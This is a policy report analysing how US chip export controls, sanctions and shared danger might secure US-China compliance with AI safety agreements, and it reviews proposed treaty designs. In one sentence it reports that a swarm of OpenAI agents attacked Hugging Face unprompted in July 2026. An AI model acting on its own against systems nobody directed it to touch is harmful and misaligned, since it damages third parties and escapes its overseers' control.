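# Export controls, sanctions and shared interests as means of securing compliance with AI safety agreements between the United States and China

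## Safety rules, export controls and sanctions: what the terms cover

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems. Researchers, officials and some of the companies have proposed that the two states accept common rules on how they develop and use these systems, since a serious accident or a stolen model in one country could harm people in both. A safety regime is a set of such rules, together with any bodies that run it. It may be legally binding or only a political promise. Either way, no court or police force can make the two governments comply, so a great deal depends on what would lead each to join and then keep to the rules. Writers on this question have looked mainly to the advanced chips that AI needs (which the United States and its partners largely control), economic sanctions, and both states' interest in avoiding a disaster.

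Since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, for what others call AI, and recent American rules apply the term even to ordinary chips and software.

### Joining an agreement and keeping it

Participation is a state's decision to join an agreement. Compliance is doing what it agreed to do, for whatever reason. India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it cannot breach it. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and then ran a large secret weapons programme for more than fifteen years. Defection is breaking an agreement, openly or in secret, or leaving it to gain an advantage. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

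Because compliance counts whatever its reason, a government that lacks the chips to train a model above an agreed size complies with the limit without choosing to. The other side therefore learns very little from its good record about what it would do with more chips.

A measure that persuades a state to join an agreement may do nothing to make it comply. The promise of chips could persuade a reluctant government to sign, but stop influencing it once the chips arrive. Heavy penalties for breach give members a reason to comply, but they also discourage other states from joining.

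Private companies train nearly all the leading AI models, a complication that nuclear arms control mostly lacks. A government could keep its own promises while a firm on its territory did what the agreement forbids. An agreement therefore has to settle both what the state may do and what it must make its companies do. There is a precedent in Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires each party to prohibit anyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, and to back the prohibition with criminal law. Drafters can make this duty more or less strict. Under a rule that no company shall train a model above the limit, the state is responsible for every breach. If each party is required only to pass and enforce a law, a state remains in compliance even when a firm evades officials who honestly tried to stop it.

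### From notification to a research halt

Proposed rules differ in how much a state gives up by accepting them. Incident notification is the lightest, requiring only that each government tell the other when an AI system has caused, or might soon cause, serious harm. It does not limit research, but it takes work to set up. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency channel in September 2026, and it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

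A rule on testing before release would require developers to check a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. In a mild version, the two governments only compare testing methods; in a stricter and much harder one, each relies on the other's results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists what the parties would have to establish: that the right model is being tested, that the test reveals neither side's secrets, and that the test is effective.

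Human control of weapons means that a person, not software, makes certain military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump and Xi Jinping reached such an understanding in November 2026, though no written statement from the talks contained it. Such a rule does not restrict AI research, but its effect depends heavily on definitions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

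A limit on training compute restricts development itself. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models, and they measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10²⁶. A treaty limit would go further and prohibit runs above a set size. A country with few advanced chips could reach totals like these only slowly, if at all. The H200, a chip from the American designer Nvidia, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would need some 290 days to reach 10²⁶.

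The strictest safety rules would halt some research, such as work on systems meant to exceed human ability in every field. VOA reported that US Representative Yassamin Ansari, addressing Congress in November 2026, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. A halt that bound only American companies would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so it would probably need an international agreement to achieve much.

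No such agreement exists. As of early December 2026 the United States and China have no binding treaty on AI safety, light or demanding.

The more a rule restricts AI development, the more the parties need verification, which means checking through inspections, records or technical means whether each party complies. A government gains little from staying silent about an accident beyond avoiding embarrassment, but it might gain a technological lead by concealing a forbidden training run.

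### How American export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending specified goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for civilian goods with possible military uses, including AI chips, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS, naming the buyer, the destination and the intended use. Officials at BIS and other agencies then approve or refuse the application. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sorts the controls on China's AI industry by what triggers the licence requirement: the item, the buyer, the purpose, or the involvement of an American person.

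For chips, the item test turns on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied, and if a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. The main threshold is 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16 = 4,800) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8 = 4,800). Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length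 puts the two speeds on one scale. An H200 scores about 15,800. In this report, an advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models that is powerful enough to fall under these controls.

If the controls used TPP alone, a buyer could get round the threshold by wiring together many smaller chips. They therefore also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic die (the piece of silicon that does the computing). A chip with a TPP of exactly 1,600 meets this test if its die measures about 270 square millimetres or less. Lower bands cover weaker data-centre chips, and companies design chips to fall outside them. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,370, just under a band that starts at 2,400. The US government still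 required Nvidia to apply for a licence to sell it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

The Entity List names buyers (companies, institutions and people) whose activities BIS judges contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to send them goods under US control. Because the list works by name, a business can escape it by changing owners. Huawei, the best-known company on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020 and reportedly moved some research teams across; BIS never listed Honor, which resumed partnerships with American firms, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with a rule covering any company in which listed parties own half or more, but it later suspended the rule. The pace of listing also varies.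 The law firm Miller & Chevalier counted 82 additions in March 2025, 32 that September, 29 in October, and none in the first half of 2026.

Controls based on how goods will be used require a licence for goods that would otherwise not need one. Since October 2022 they have covered items for making advanced chips in China. Controls on persons require American citizens and firms to get a licence to support such production, even when no American product is involved.

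Most advanced chips come out of factories outside the United States, and an ordinary export law would not touch a sale from Taiwan to Shanghai. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to such sales. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip needs to meet two conditions to come under US jurisdiction:

- It must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product, and it must reach the performance levels in the controls.
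- The seller must know that the chip is going to China or into equipment bound for China. (BIS has since added other destinations.)

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools or design software, so very few advanced chips fall outside the condition about technology. BIS went further with chipmaking machines in December 2024, when it covered foreign equipment containing any amount of US-origin circuitry. CSIS reads the definition of that circuitry as so wide that effectively all chips in the world count as American. The word "know" is a weaker point because it limits a seller's liability for where its goods end up.

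A Chinese company can also get remote access to the chips by renting their computing power from a data centre in a third country, meaning any state other than the United States and China. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it changed this position with a new rule in November 2026.

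### Financial and secondary sanctions

A sanction is a penalty on trade, finance or travel that a government imposes to change or punish conduct. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers financial sanctions. It can freeze a listed person or company's property within American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to deal with them. Since international payments in dollars commonly pass through American banks, these sanctions can hurt firms that never trade directly with the United States.

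Under secondary sanctions, a foreign bank or company can lose access to American finance or markets if it does business with the target, even when that business involves no American person, product or payment. From 2012, the United States used this threat against foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil.

Like secondary sanctions, the foreign direct product rule puts pressure on companies outside the United States, but it applies only to products made with American technology at some stage. Secondary sanctions can put pressure on any foreign company with something to lose in the United States. If China built AI chips on a production line free of American technology, the rule would not cover them, but secondary sanctions could still deter foreign buyers.

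Export controls and sanctions overlap. A chip control kept as a standing precaution is not a sanction in the sense above, but the same control would be one if Washington imposed or tightened it in response to a broken promise.

### Where the leverage comes from

Chip controls can hurt because the making of an advanced AI chip passes through a few countries and, at some steps, very few companies.

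| Step | What happens | Who dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits with specialist software | United States (Nvidia, AMD) |
| Lithography machines | A supplier builds the machines that print circuits on silicon with light | Netherlands (ASML) |
| Fabrication | A factory turns silicon wafers into working chips | Taiwan (TSMC) |
| Memory | Memory makers stack the fast memory that feeds data to the processor | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) |
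| Packaging | A plant joins processor and memory into one unit | Taiwan (TSMC), for the advanced kind |

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which are needed to make the most advanced chips. Memory also matters, because a fast processor wastes much of its speed if it has to wait for data. BIS has controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory to all of China since December 2024. China's strength is further up the supply chain, in materials such as gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets, on which it has its own export controls.

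The United States dominates one of the five steps outright, though it also supplies important tools and software for the others. The rest of its leverage depends on allies. It can apply the foreign direct product rule to allied companies or persuade allied governments to adopt controls themselves, as the Netherlands and Japan did for chipmaking equipment in 2023. Those governments have fewer legal powers. CSIS found that no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule and that the European Union has to use sanctions law to restrict named companies. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral body that keeps common control lists, needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years to add an item.

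This makes it harder to cut off supply after a breach and restore it afterwards, because several governments would have to act together quickly. Some coordination is under way. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA's list of signatories does not include the Netherlands or Taiwan.

### One licence, two purposes

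Denial means withholding a technology to keep a rival from having it, whatever the rival does. Conditional access means supplying it only to those who follow stated rules, and restoring supply if they break the rules and later comply again. A government's policy is denial if China could follow every rule without any change in its chip supply.

In American law both policies run through the same licence. The difference lies in the review policy, which tells officials how to treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they start from refusal. Under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, the H200 among them, from presumed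 refusal to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders;
- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access;
- an independent American laboratory will test the chips before they leave.

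More powerful chips stay under the presumption of denial. A single paragraph of the regulations thus serves both purposes, and a performance threshold determines which one applies.

None of these conditions concerns AI safety, and they apply to the exporter and the buyer, not to the Chinese government. To use the licence to secure compliance with a safety agreement, BIS would have to add a condition about what Beijing and its companies do. That would be a large political step, but it does not seem to need a new kind of legal tool. BIS can also act quickly. The January rule took effect on the day it was published, and the 2018 Act lets BIS skip the usual public comment period. Washington could therefore restore supply promptly after China returned to compliance, but a later administration could cut it off just as quickly when China had done nothing wrong.

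The Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials object to exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. They point out that the United States used to refuse when China tried to negotiate on such terms. Scher and Thiergart, who favour preparing for agreements, concede that if strong chip controls and very strong security around American models preserved the US lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, without an agreement, at least in the short term.

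Three views of what to do follow from all this.

Supporters of conditional access argue that China should receive advanced AI chips only while it follows agreed safety rules, and should regain access when it complies again after a breach.

Supporters of denial believe the United States should keep its lead and not trade chips for promises. Some want even tighter controls. In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, for example, McGuire (2025) called for country-wide restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

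Those who rely on shared danger to secure compliance argue that AI threatens both states enough to make an agreement self-enforcing, meaning that each prefers to keep it as long as the other does, without an outside authority to compel them. Xi appealed to such a common interest in November 2026 when he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

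## The view that access to chips should depend on keeping safety rules

Supporters of conditional access assume that every ambitious AI programme needs a steady supply of new chips. A state that broke the safety rules would lose that supply and fall behind in AI as its rivals moved on to better chips.

Part of the appeal of withholding new chips is that it makes it harder for a state to continue the training that the rules forbid. An oil embargo, by contrast, hurts a government but leaves its data centres running. Suppliers also don't have to seize or freeze anything to impose the penalty, only stop delivering chips.

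Researchers published four detailed designs between 2023 and 2025 for a system that makes access to chips depend on keeping safety rules. The designs differ on who should run the system and, most of all, on whether it would include China.

### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the oldest design, which is modelled on the way governments keep unsafe foreign airlines out of their airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well each government supervises its airlines. ICAO has no power to ground planes, so its members enforce the standards. The US aviation regulator may bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if the country falls short of ICAO standards, and Chinese law accepts foreign flight crews' licences only if they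 were issued under rules that meet the ICAO minimum. China therefore already takes part in a system of this kind. Aviation is an easier case, though, because the great powers want much the same thing from air safety, while their interests in AI diverge, as Trager and colleagues acknowledge.

For AI they propose an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work like this:

1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators, and each state puts them into its own law. The suggested standards include licences for models trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ operations, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 top-grade chips.
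2. The IAIO certifies countries, not companies. Its assessors check that a country has the right laws and that its officials can reliably enforce them.
3. Certified states ban imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country. They can also refuse to sell that country chips and other inputs for AI.
4. An excluded country would presumably regain its trade by earning certification. In aviation, other countries help with this. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the safety concern.

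The import ban gives the scheme leverage over countries that could manage without the best chips, because their companies would still lose foreign customers. But it would be harder to enforce than an airline ban, because customs officers can see a plane but can't tell which AI model a piece of software uses.

International rules are usually hard to enforce because punishing an offender also hurts the punisher. A state that stops selling chips to an offender loses the sales, so each state would rather leave the job to others. Under the 2023 design, states could address this by making the trade barriers part of the certification standard itself, so that a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, and governments would have to coordinate to prevent it.

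Certification covers only civilian AI, not systems that a state builds under its direct authority for the military or the intelligence services. A certificate also would not guarantee access to chips. Trager and colleagues expect exporting governments to keep weighing other concerns, such as security, before allowing a sale. Washington could therefore block sales even if China met every standard, which makes the offer much less attractive to Beijing.

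### Paying states to join

A poor country may not be able to afford many chips, so the threat of losing them means little to it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adds a payment as a further incentive. Cullen O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing civilian nuclear technology while limiting its dangers.

Members of Chips for Peace would promise to regulate the most capable AI systems on their own territory, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undercutting these rules. The benefits could include subsidised use of leading models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity or cash. O'Keefe wants the receiving countries to take the lead in saying what would make membership worthwhile, partly because many of them feel that similar promises about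 nuclear energy were largely unfulfilled.

Member states would negotiate the safety standards, a central organisation would publish them, and each government would apply them at home. To check compliance, the organisation would send inspectors, members would assess one another, and the most powerful members would use their intelligence services, police and diplomats to find and correct lapses. A government that failed these checks would risk being expelled and losing access to advanced AI hardware and software. Since membership would be open to most states that accept all its terms, an expelled state could presumably rejoin on the same basis.

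O'Keefe recognises that a state could collect the chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it receives under the agreement and then leave. He asks for benefits that remain safe even if the recipient defects, but doesn't settle how to provide them. Offering access to a model is clearly safer than handing over its weights, because the coalition can cut off access to a model in its own data centre within minutes but can't take back weights that a government has already copied.

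### Chips that go out of date

This problem may be partly limited in the case of chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because each generation falls behind within a few years or even months. A state that left the agreement with a large stockpile would soon need the same suppliers again.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows exports of nuclear material only to states that keep the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new International AI Agency would help write safeguards for AI and monitor whether states follow them. Parties to the agreement would not sell large quantities of the most advanced chips, or the equipment to make them, to any state without a finding of compliance.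 If an excluded state later comes into compliance, the participating states can reconsider its case. That wording leaves the decision to the sellers, so a good report from the agency would not automatically restore supply.

The agreement would grow out of existing export controls in four phases:

- Suppliers give each advanced chip a unique number and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
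- Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded owner answers for any chip that has gone missing.
- Manufacturers build controls into the chips. One type of chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a fresh digital approval.
- Only then do the participating states make sales conditional on the safety rules.

A government could justify the first three phases as protection against smuggling, even if nobody ever signed a safety agreement. This seems to me the most practical feature of the design, because no one has to commit to the final phase now.

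Belfield also says the supplying countries would want such an agreement because, having imposed costly rules on their own companies, they would not want another state to become a "compute haven", using weak rules to attract developers as tax havens attract money. He expects objections from big chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Others could complain, as they do about the nuclear treaty, that a few states were deciding who may have a dangerous technology.

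How much a state suffers from having only old chips depends on what it wants to do with them. A company competing to build the world's best model suffers badly, but a government that only wants to reach some fixed, dangerous level of ability may not, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. By one estimate, the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a set of chips that needed nine months to train a model of a given ability would need three months a year later and one month the year after that, so withholding new chips would slow such a government less and less.

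Belfield thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes Beijing, because of the general rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and fears of espionage. He defends the idea by arguing that China had no access to advanced chips anyway, so an agreement would at least offer it a way to get some. That was a fair point in 2024, but it is weaker now that Chinese buyers can seek H200s without any AI safety condition. Washington cannot easily add such a condition later to chips it already sells without one, but it can still bargain with the more powerful chips it withholds.

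### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

The most demanding design puts the United States and China in charge together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would halt progress towards such a system, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers superhuman AI a likely cause of human extinction. They define artificial superintelligence as an AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a far narrower meaning than the Trump administration gives "super intelligence".

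It limits the computing that goes into training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ | Prohibited |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so their proposed treaty limits the number of operations used in training. They call the specific limits best guesses. The main limit is low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times what the treaty would allow. Since better methods could make small training runs dangerous too, the treaty would also prohibit research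 aimed at more capable general AI.

A second set of limits applies to the chips. Within 120 days, each member must place every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a declared, monitored facility. An H100 computes about as fast as an H200, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At half their top speed on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to escape monitoring would therefore be too slow to make a prohibited run practical.

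An Executive Council governs the treaty. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and it can act only if both agree. Below it, a technical body coordinates inspections and keeps the definitions up to date. In an emergency, the body's director can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

Countries outside the coalition face much heavier restrictions than under the other designs. By default, members refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Members also need authorisation to sell them other advanced chips, meaning those made with the 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Non-members could still rent computing power in monitored data centres abroad, though the coalition could stop that too.

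Members can normally buy AI chips from one another, but the United States and China must both approve every sale of chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then leave with factories that would keep producing for years.

A member accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not satisfy the complaining state, that state can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's call. If the Council finds a violation, it can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. As a last resort, a member may also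 take these actions on its own judgement if it has credible evidence of a forbidden project anywhere in the world. They must end once the coalition certifies that the project has stopped, or once the offender has verifiably handed over or destroyed the equipment. A state that returned to good standing would presumably buy chips on the same terms as any other member.

A state that wanted to leave the treaty would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. The authors admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. They also accept that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI and that neither government was ready to sign it in 2025.

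### A middle-sized state decides whether to join

A hypothetical country of 40 million people has good universities, a growing software industry and no chip factories. Its government wants 20,000 advanced chips for a national data centre, and a coalition offers to sell them if the country joins.

The most obvious gain for a member country is access to chips. Membership also keeps foreign markets open to its AI products and makes its people somewhat safer, because an AI-assisted attack or accident abroad could easily reach them. The country might receive aid of the kind O'Keefe proposes. It also would not need to build an expensive regulator, since the IAIO would monitor companies directly for any government that asked, and the state would only have to handle the legal penalties.

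Against this, the government has to pass new laws, admit foreign inspectors and turn away developers who are looking for weak rules. It also has to stop trading in AI with any neighbour that stays out of the agreement. Larger states would write most of the rules. A ban on giant training runs would affect the country even though none of its companies has a leading model. At 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, 20,000 H200s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours. The new data centre could therefore break the strictest treaty over a weekend, so the country would have to accept permanent monitoring there.

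For illustration, suppose officials value the chips at 100 and put the total burden of membership at 30. If nobody else sells such chips, joining is worth 70 and staying out is worth nothing, so the country joins.

Now suppose a rival supplier sells somewhat worse chips without asking for any safety rules, and officials value that offer at 60. Joining is still better by 10. If the rival's chips improve until the offer is worth 80, the country stays out. The rival can keep the country from joining even with worse chips, as long as the difference in value is smaller than what the country would lose by following the rules.

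The coalition could then add aid worth 15, raising the value of joining to 85. It could also use the import ban. If a third of the 80 that staying out is worth depends on selling AI products to coalition members, the ban cuts that value to about 53, and the country joins after all. This is a strong argument for including an import ban, because the ban still works when the suppliers have lost their monopoly on chips.

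China is the most plausible rival supplier, although its ability to export advanced chips depends on how many it can make beyond its own needs. O'Keefe expected Chips for Peace to compete with Chinese offers of technological aid with fewer conditions. China is also a huge market, so the imaginary country could replace some of the customers it lost by selling there. If China helped to lead the coalition, as in the 2025 draft treaty, the country would have no other major supplier or market to turn to. Bringing China in would therefore do more than any other change to make the offer hard for third countries to refuse.

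Washington has some experience of bargaining with third countries over chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and capped chip shipments to many of them. The caps annoyed allies as well as rivals. Turkel, in a commentary for the Hudson Institute, lists the NATO members Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania among the discontented allies. When the Trump administration moved to replace the rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India and Poland, and using chips to strike deals with states not firmly on either side. But it warned that overly tight controls would shut American companies out of major foreign markets. The think tank CNAS (2025) advised Washington to keep building secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, under safeguards to ensure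 that both stayed behind the United States in computing power.

These cases suggest that chips give Washington bargaining power with states that have money but no chip industry. They are weaker evidence that chips can secure compliance with safety rules, because a Gulf government gives up little it wanted when it promises to keep American chips away from China, but might give up much more by limiting its own AI development.

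### Who penalises the United States or China?

The imaginary country behaves because larger states could cut it off. Nobody stands behind the larger states in the same way.

Suppose an American company trained an unlicensed model and the US government knowingly allowed it. Under the certification design, the United States should lose its certificate, and every certified country should then ban American AI products and stop selling chips to the United States. The allies that dominate chipmaking could together cut off the supply, but they seem unlikely to do so because they depend on the United States for their defence and their economies rely on American software.

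Making enforcement automatic helps less against the United States than against a small state. It stops governments from quietly leaving enforcement to others, but it does not reduce the harm they suffer by enforcing. If cutting off America would hurt them too much, governments can change the rules or leave the organisation. Trager and colleagues concede that if one key state left, others could follow, after which only the weaker version of the scheme might survive, if any version did. They reply that compulsory enforcement has worked in parts of maritime regulation. But a port that turns away a badly run ship loses one customer, while a country that bans American AI could lose services that half its companies use.

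O'Keefe hopes that allies will write procedures to restrain the more powerful among them, but he relies on those same countries to find and correct everyone else's violations. He also acknowledges that governments may go easy on their national champions and would find it even harder to regulate their own AI projects. Other countries would not support a rule for long if Washington enforced it abroad but not at home.

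Belfield's design contains a better tool, though he presents it mainly as a defence against smuggling. Manufacturers could build chips that begin a very large training run only after several parties have approved it. If allied governments held some of the approvals, they could block an American run without imposing sanctions. The United States would have to accept that veto in advance. The technology is also not ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 estimate, expected reliable controls of this general kind to take another two to five years. With China outside the agreement, allied vetoes would not stop a Chinese project that used Chinese chips.

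The draft treaty does bind China, but its Council decides by consensus. Read literally, this lets an accused superpower veto both an inspection of its own site and a finding that it broke the rules.

Scher and colleagues reply that each superpower would have inspectors at the other's declared facilities and run its own intelligence effort, so neither would depend on the Council to learn of a breach. That helps, but a careful cheat would work at a secret site. They add that each could also act alone, even by military strike, and that the treaty commits the target not to treat a measured strike as a provocation. I doubt any government would keep that promise. Their precedents are attacks on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. An American president who thought of bombing a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese leader who thought of bombing an American one, would have to consider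 the risk of nuclear war, and the other side would know it.

Their remaining reply is that a race to superintelligence would be a disaster for both countries, so a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. If that is right, the two superpowers would comply because of the shared danger rather than the threat of losing chips, and conditional access would mostly serve to keep third countries from undercutting them.

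Chips also give the two governments very unequal power over each other. The United States and its partners could stop selling chips to China if it broke the rules, but China would have no chip supply to cut off if the United States broke them, and would need some other form of pressure. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably object to tying China's compliance to American deliveries when Beijing gets no similar leverage over Washington.

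Scher and colleagues mention a remedy that they leave out of their draft. Each government could install switches in the other's large data centres that would let it shut them down permanently after a breach. Both could then impose the same penalty without bombing. But each would also be letting its rival disable much of its AI industry, perhaps in the middle of a crisis over Taiwan and because of a false accusation.

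## The view that the United States should keep its lead and not trade chips for promises

Supporters of denying China chips expect that, under a bargain, China would take the chips, use them to catch up, and follow the safety rules only where doing so required little sacrifice. In their view, the United States would have given up its main advantage in AI in exchange for a promise.

### The argument for denial

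This view starts from the claim that advanced AI may decide which country is strongest. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that AI would drive both economic growth and military affairs. He pointed to Israel's strikes on dozens of Iranian military and nuclear leaders on the first night of the 2025 war. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, envisions a bigger change. He told ChinaTalk in 2025 that a large number of extremely smart AI systems, able to control anything in the virtual world, would be a source of great power. AI has not yet settled a contest between great powers, but the case for denying China chips requires only a fair chance that it will, because a country that fell behind might never recover.

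Supporters of this view also distrust the Chinese government. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China will take part in AI arms control only as far as its leaders expect a comparative advantage from it. By that reasoning, China might honor a promise to report accidents but would not honor one that really held back its AI.

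Feith grants that China has world-class engineers, enormous energy resources and sophisticated AI companies, but calls computing power its principal chokepoint. Chhabra (2025), who heads national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Feith wants Congress to block every route by which China gets American computing power: direct sales, smuggling, remote access and chipmaking machines. He would also act against distillation, in which a company trains its model on a better model's answers. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China these things as broadly as it can, both on its own and by pressing its allies.

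A milder policy would sell China chips that are a generation or two old. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra objects that this approach comes from the wrong period. It became popular after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no great enemy. During the Cold War, CoCom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls, did not aim to keep the Soviet Union just two generations behind. Washington's current policy of licensing the H200 but withholding Nvidia's newer chips looks rather like the approach he rejects.

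Supporters also reject the idea that selling chips would keep China dependent on American suppliers. Chhabra describes a pattern in which China buys a technology until it can make its own, pushes out the American competitor, and then goes after the world market. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without any comparable American controls to provoke it.

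### What a lead is for

People who agree on all this still want the lead for different reasons.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is reasonable, because a defender with the better model can often find and repair software flaws before an attacker with a weaker one exploits them. Feith's testimony reflects a similar outlook, though it does not discuss safety agreements. He presents Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI could become in cyberattacks, expects similar moments in biology, and concludes that America should not help China develop such capabilities.

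A lead gives only limited protection. A better model can repair software, but it cannot quickly cure people if someone uses a somewhat weaker model to help make a pathogen. A lead also does not protect against accidents in the leading country. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

Others want a lead because it would let the United States slow down. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend extending the American lead to have more time to manage risks and to gain leverage in international negotiations. Their main concern is AI that automates AI research. Anthropic argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead so that they can shape the rules and norms for AI. China Books Review's *Before parity* comes closest to the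 position of those who support conditional access. It recommends "restrained advantage and conditional cooperation" during the short period before China matches the United States.

By Bessent's reasoning, there may never be a good time to sell China better chips. But those who want the lead for the time and leverage it provides have to use it up at some point, either by slowing down or by giving something up in a negotiation.

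### Amodei on chips and on a deal with China

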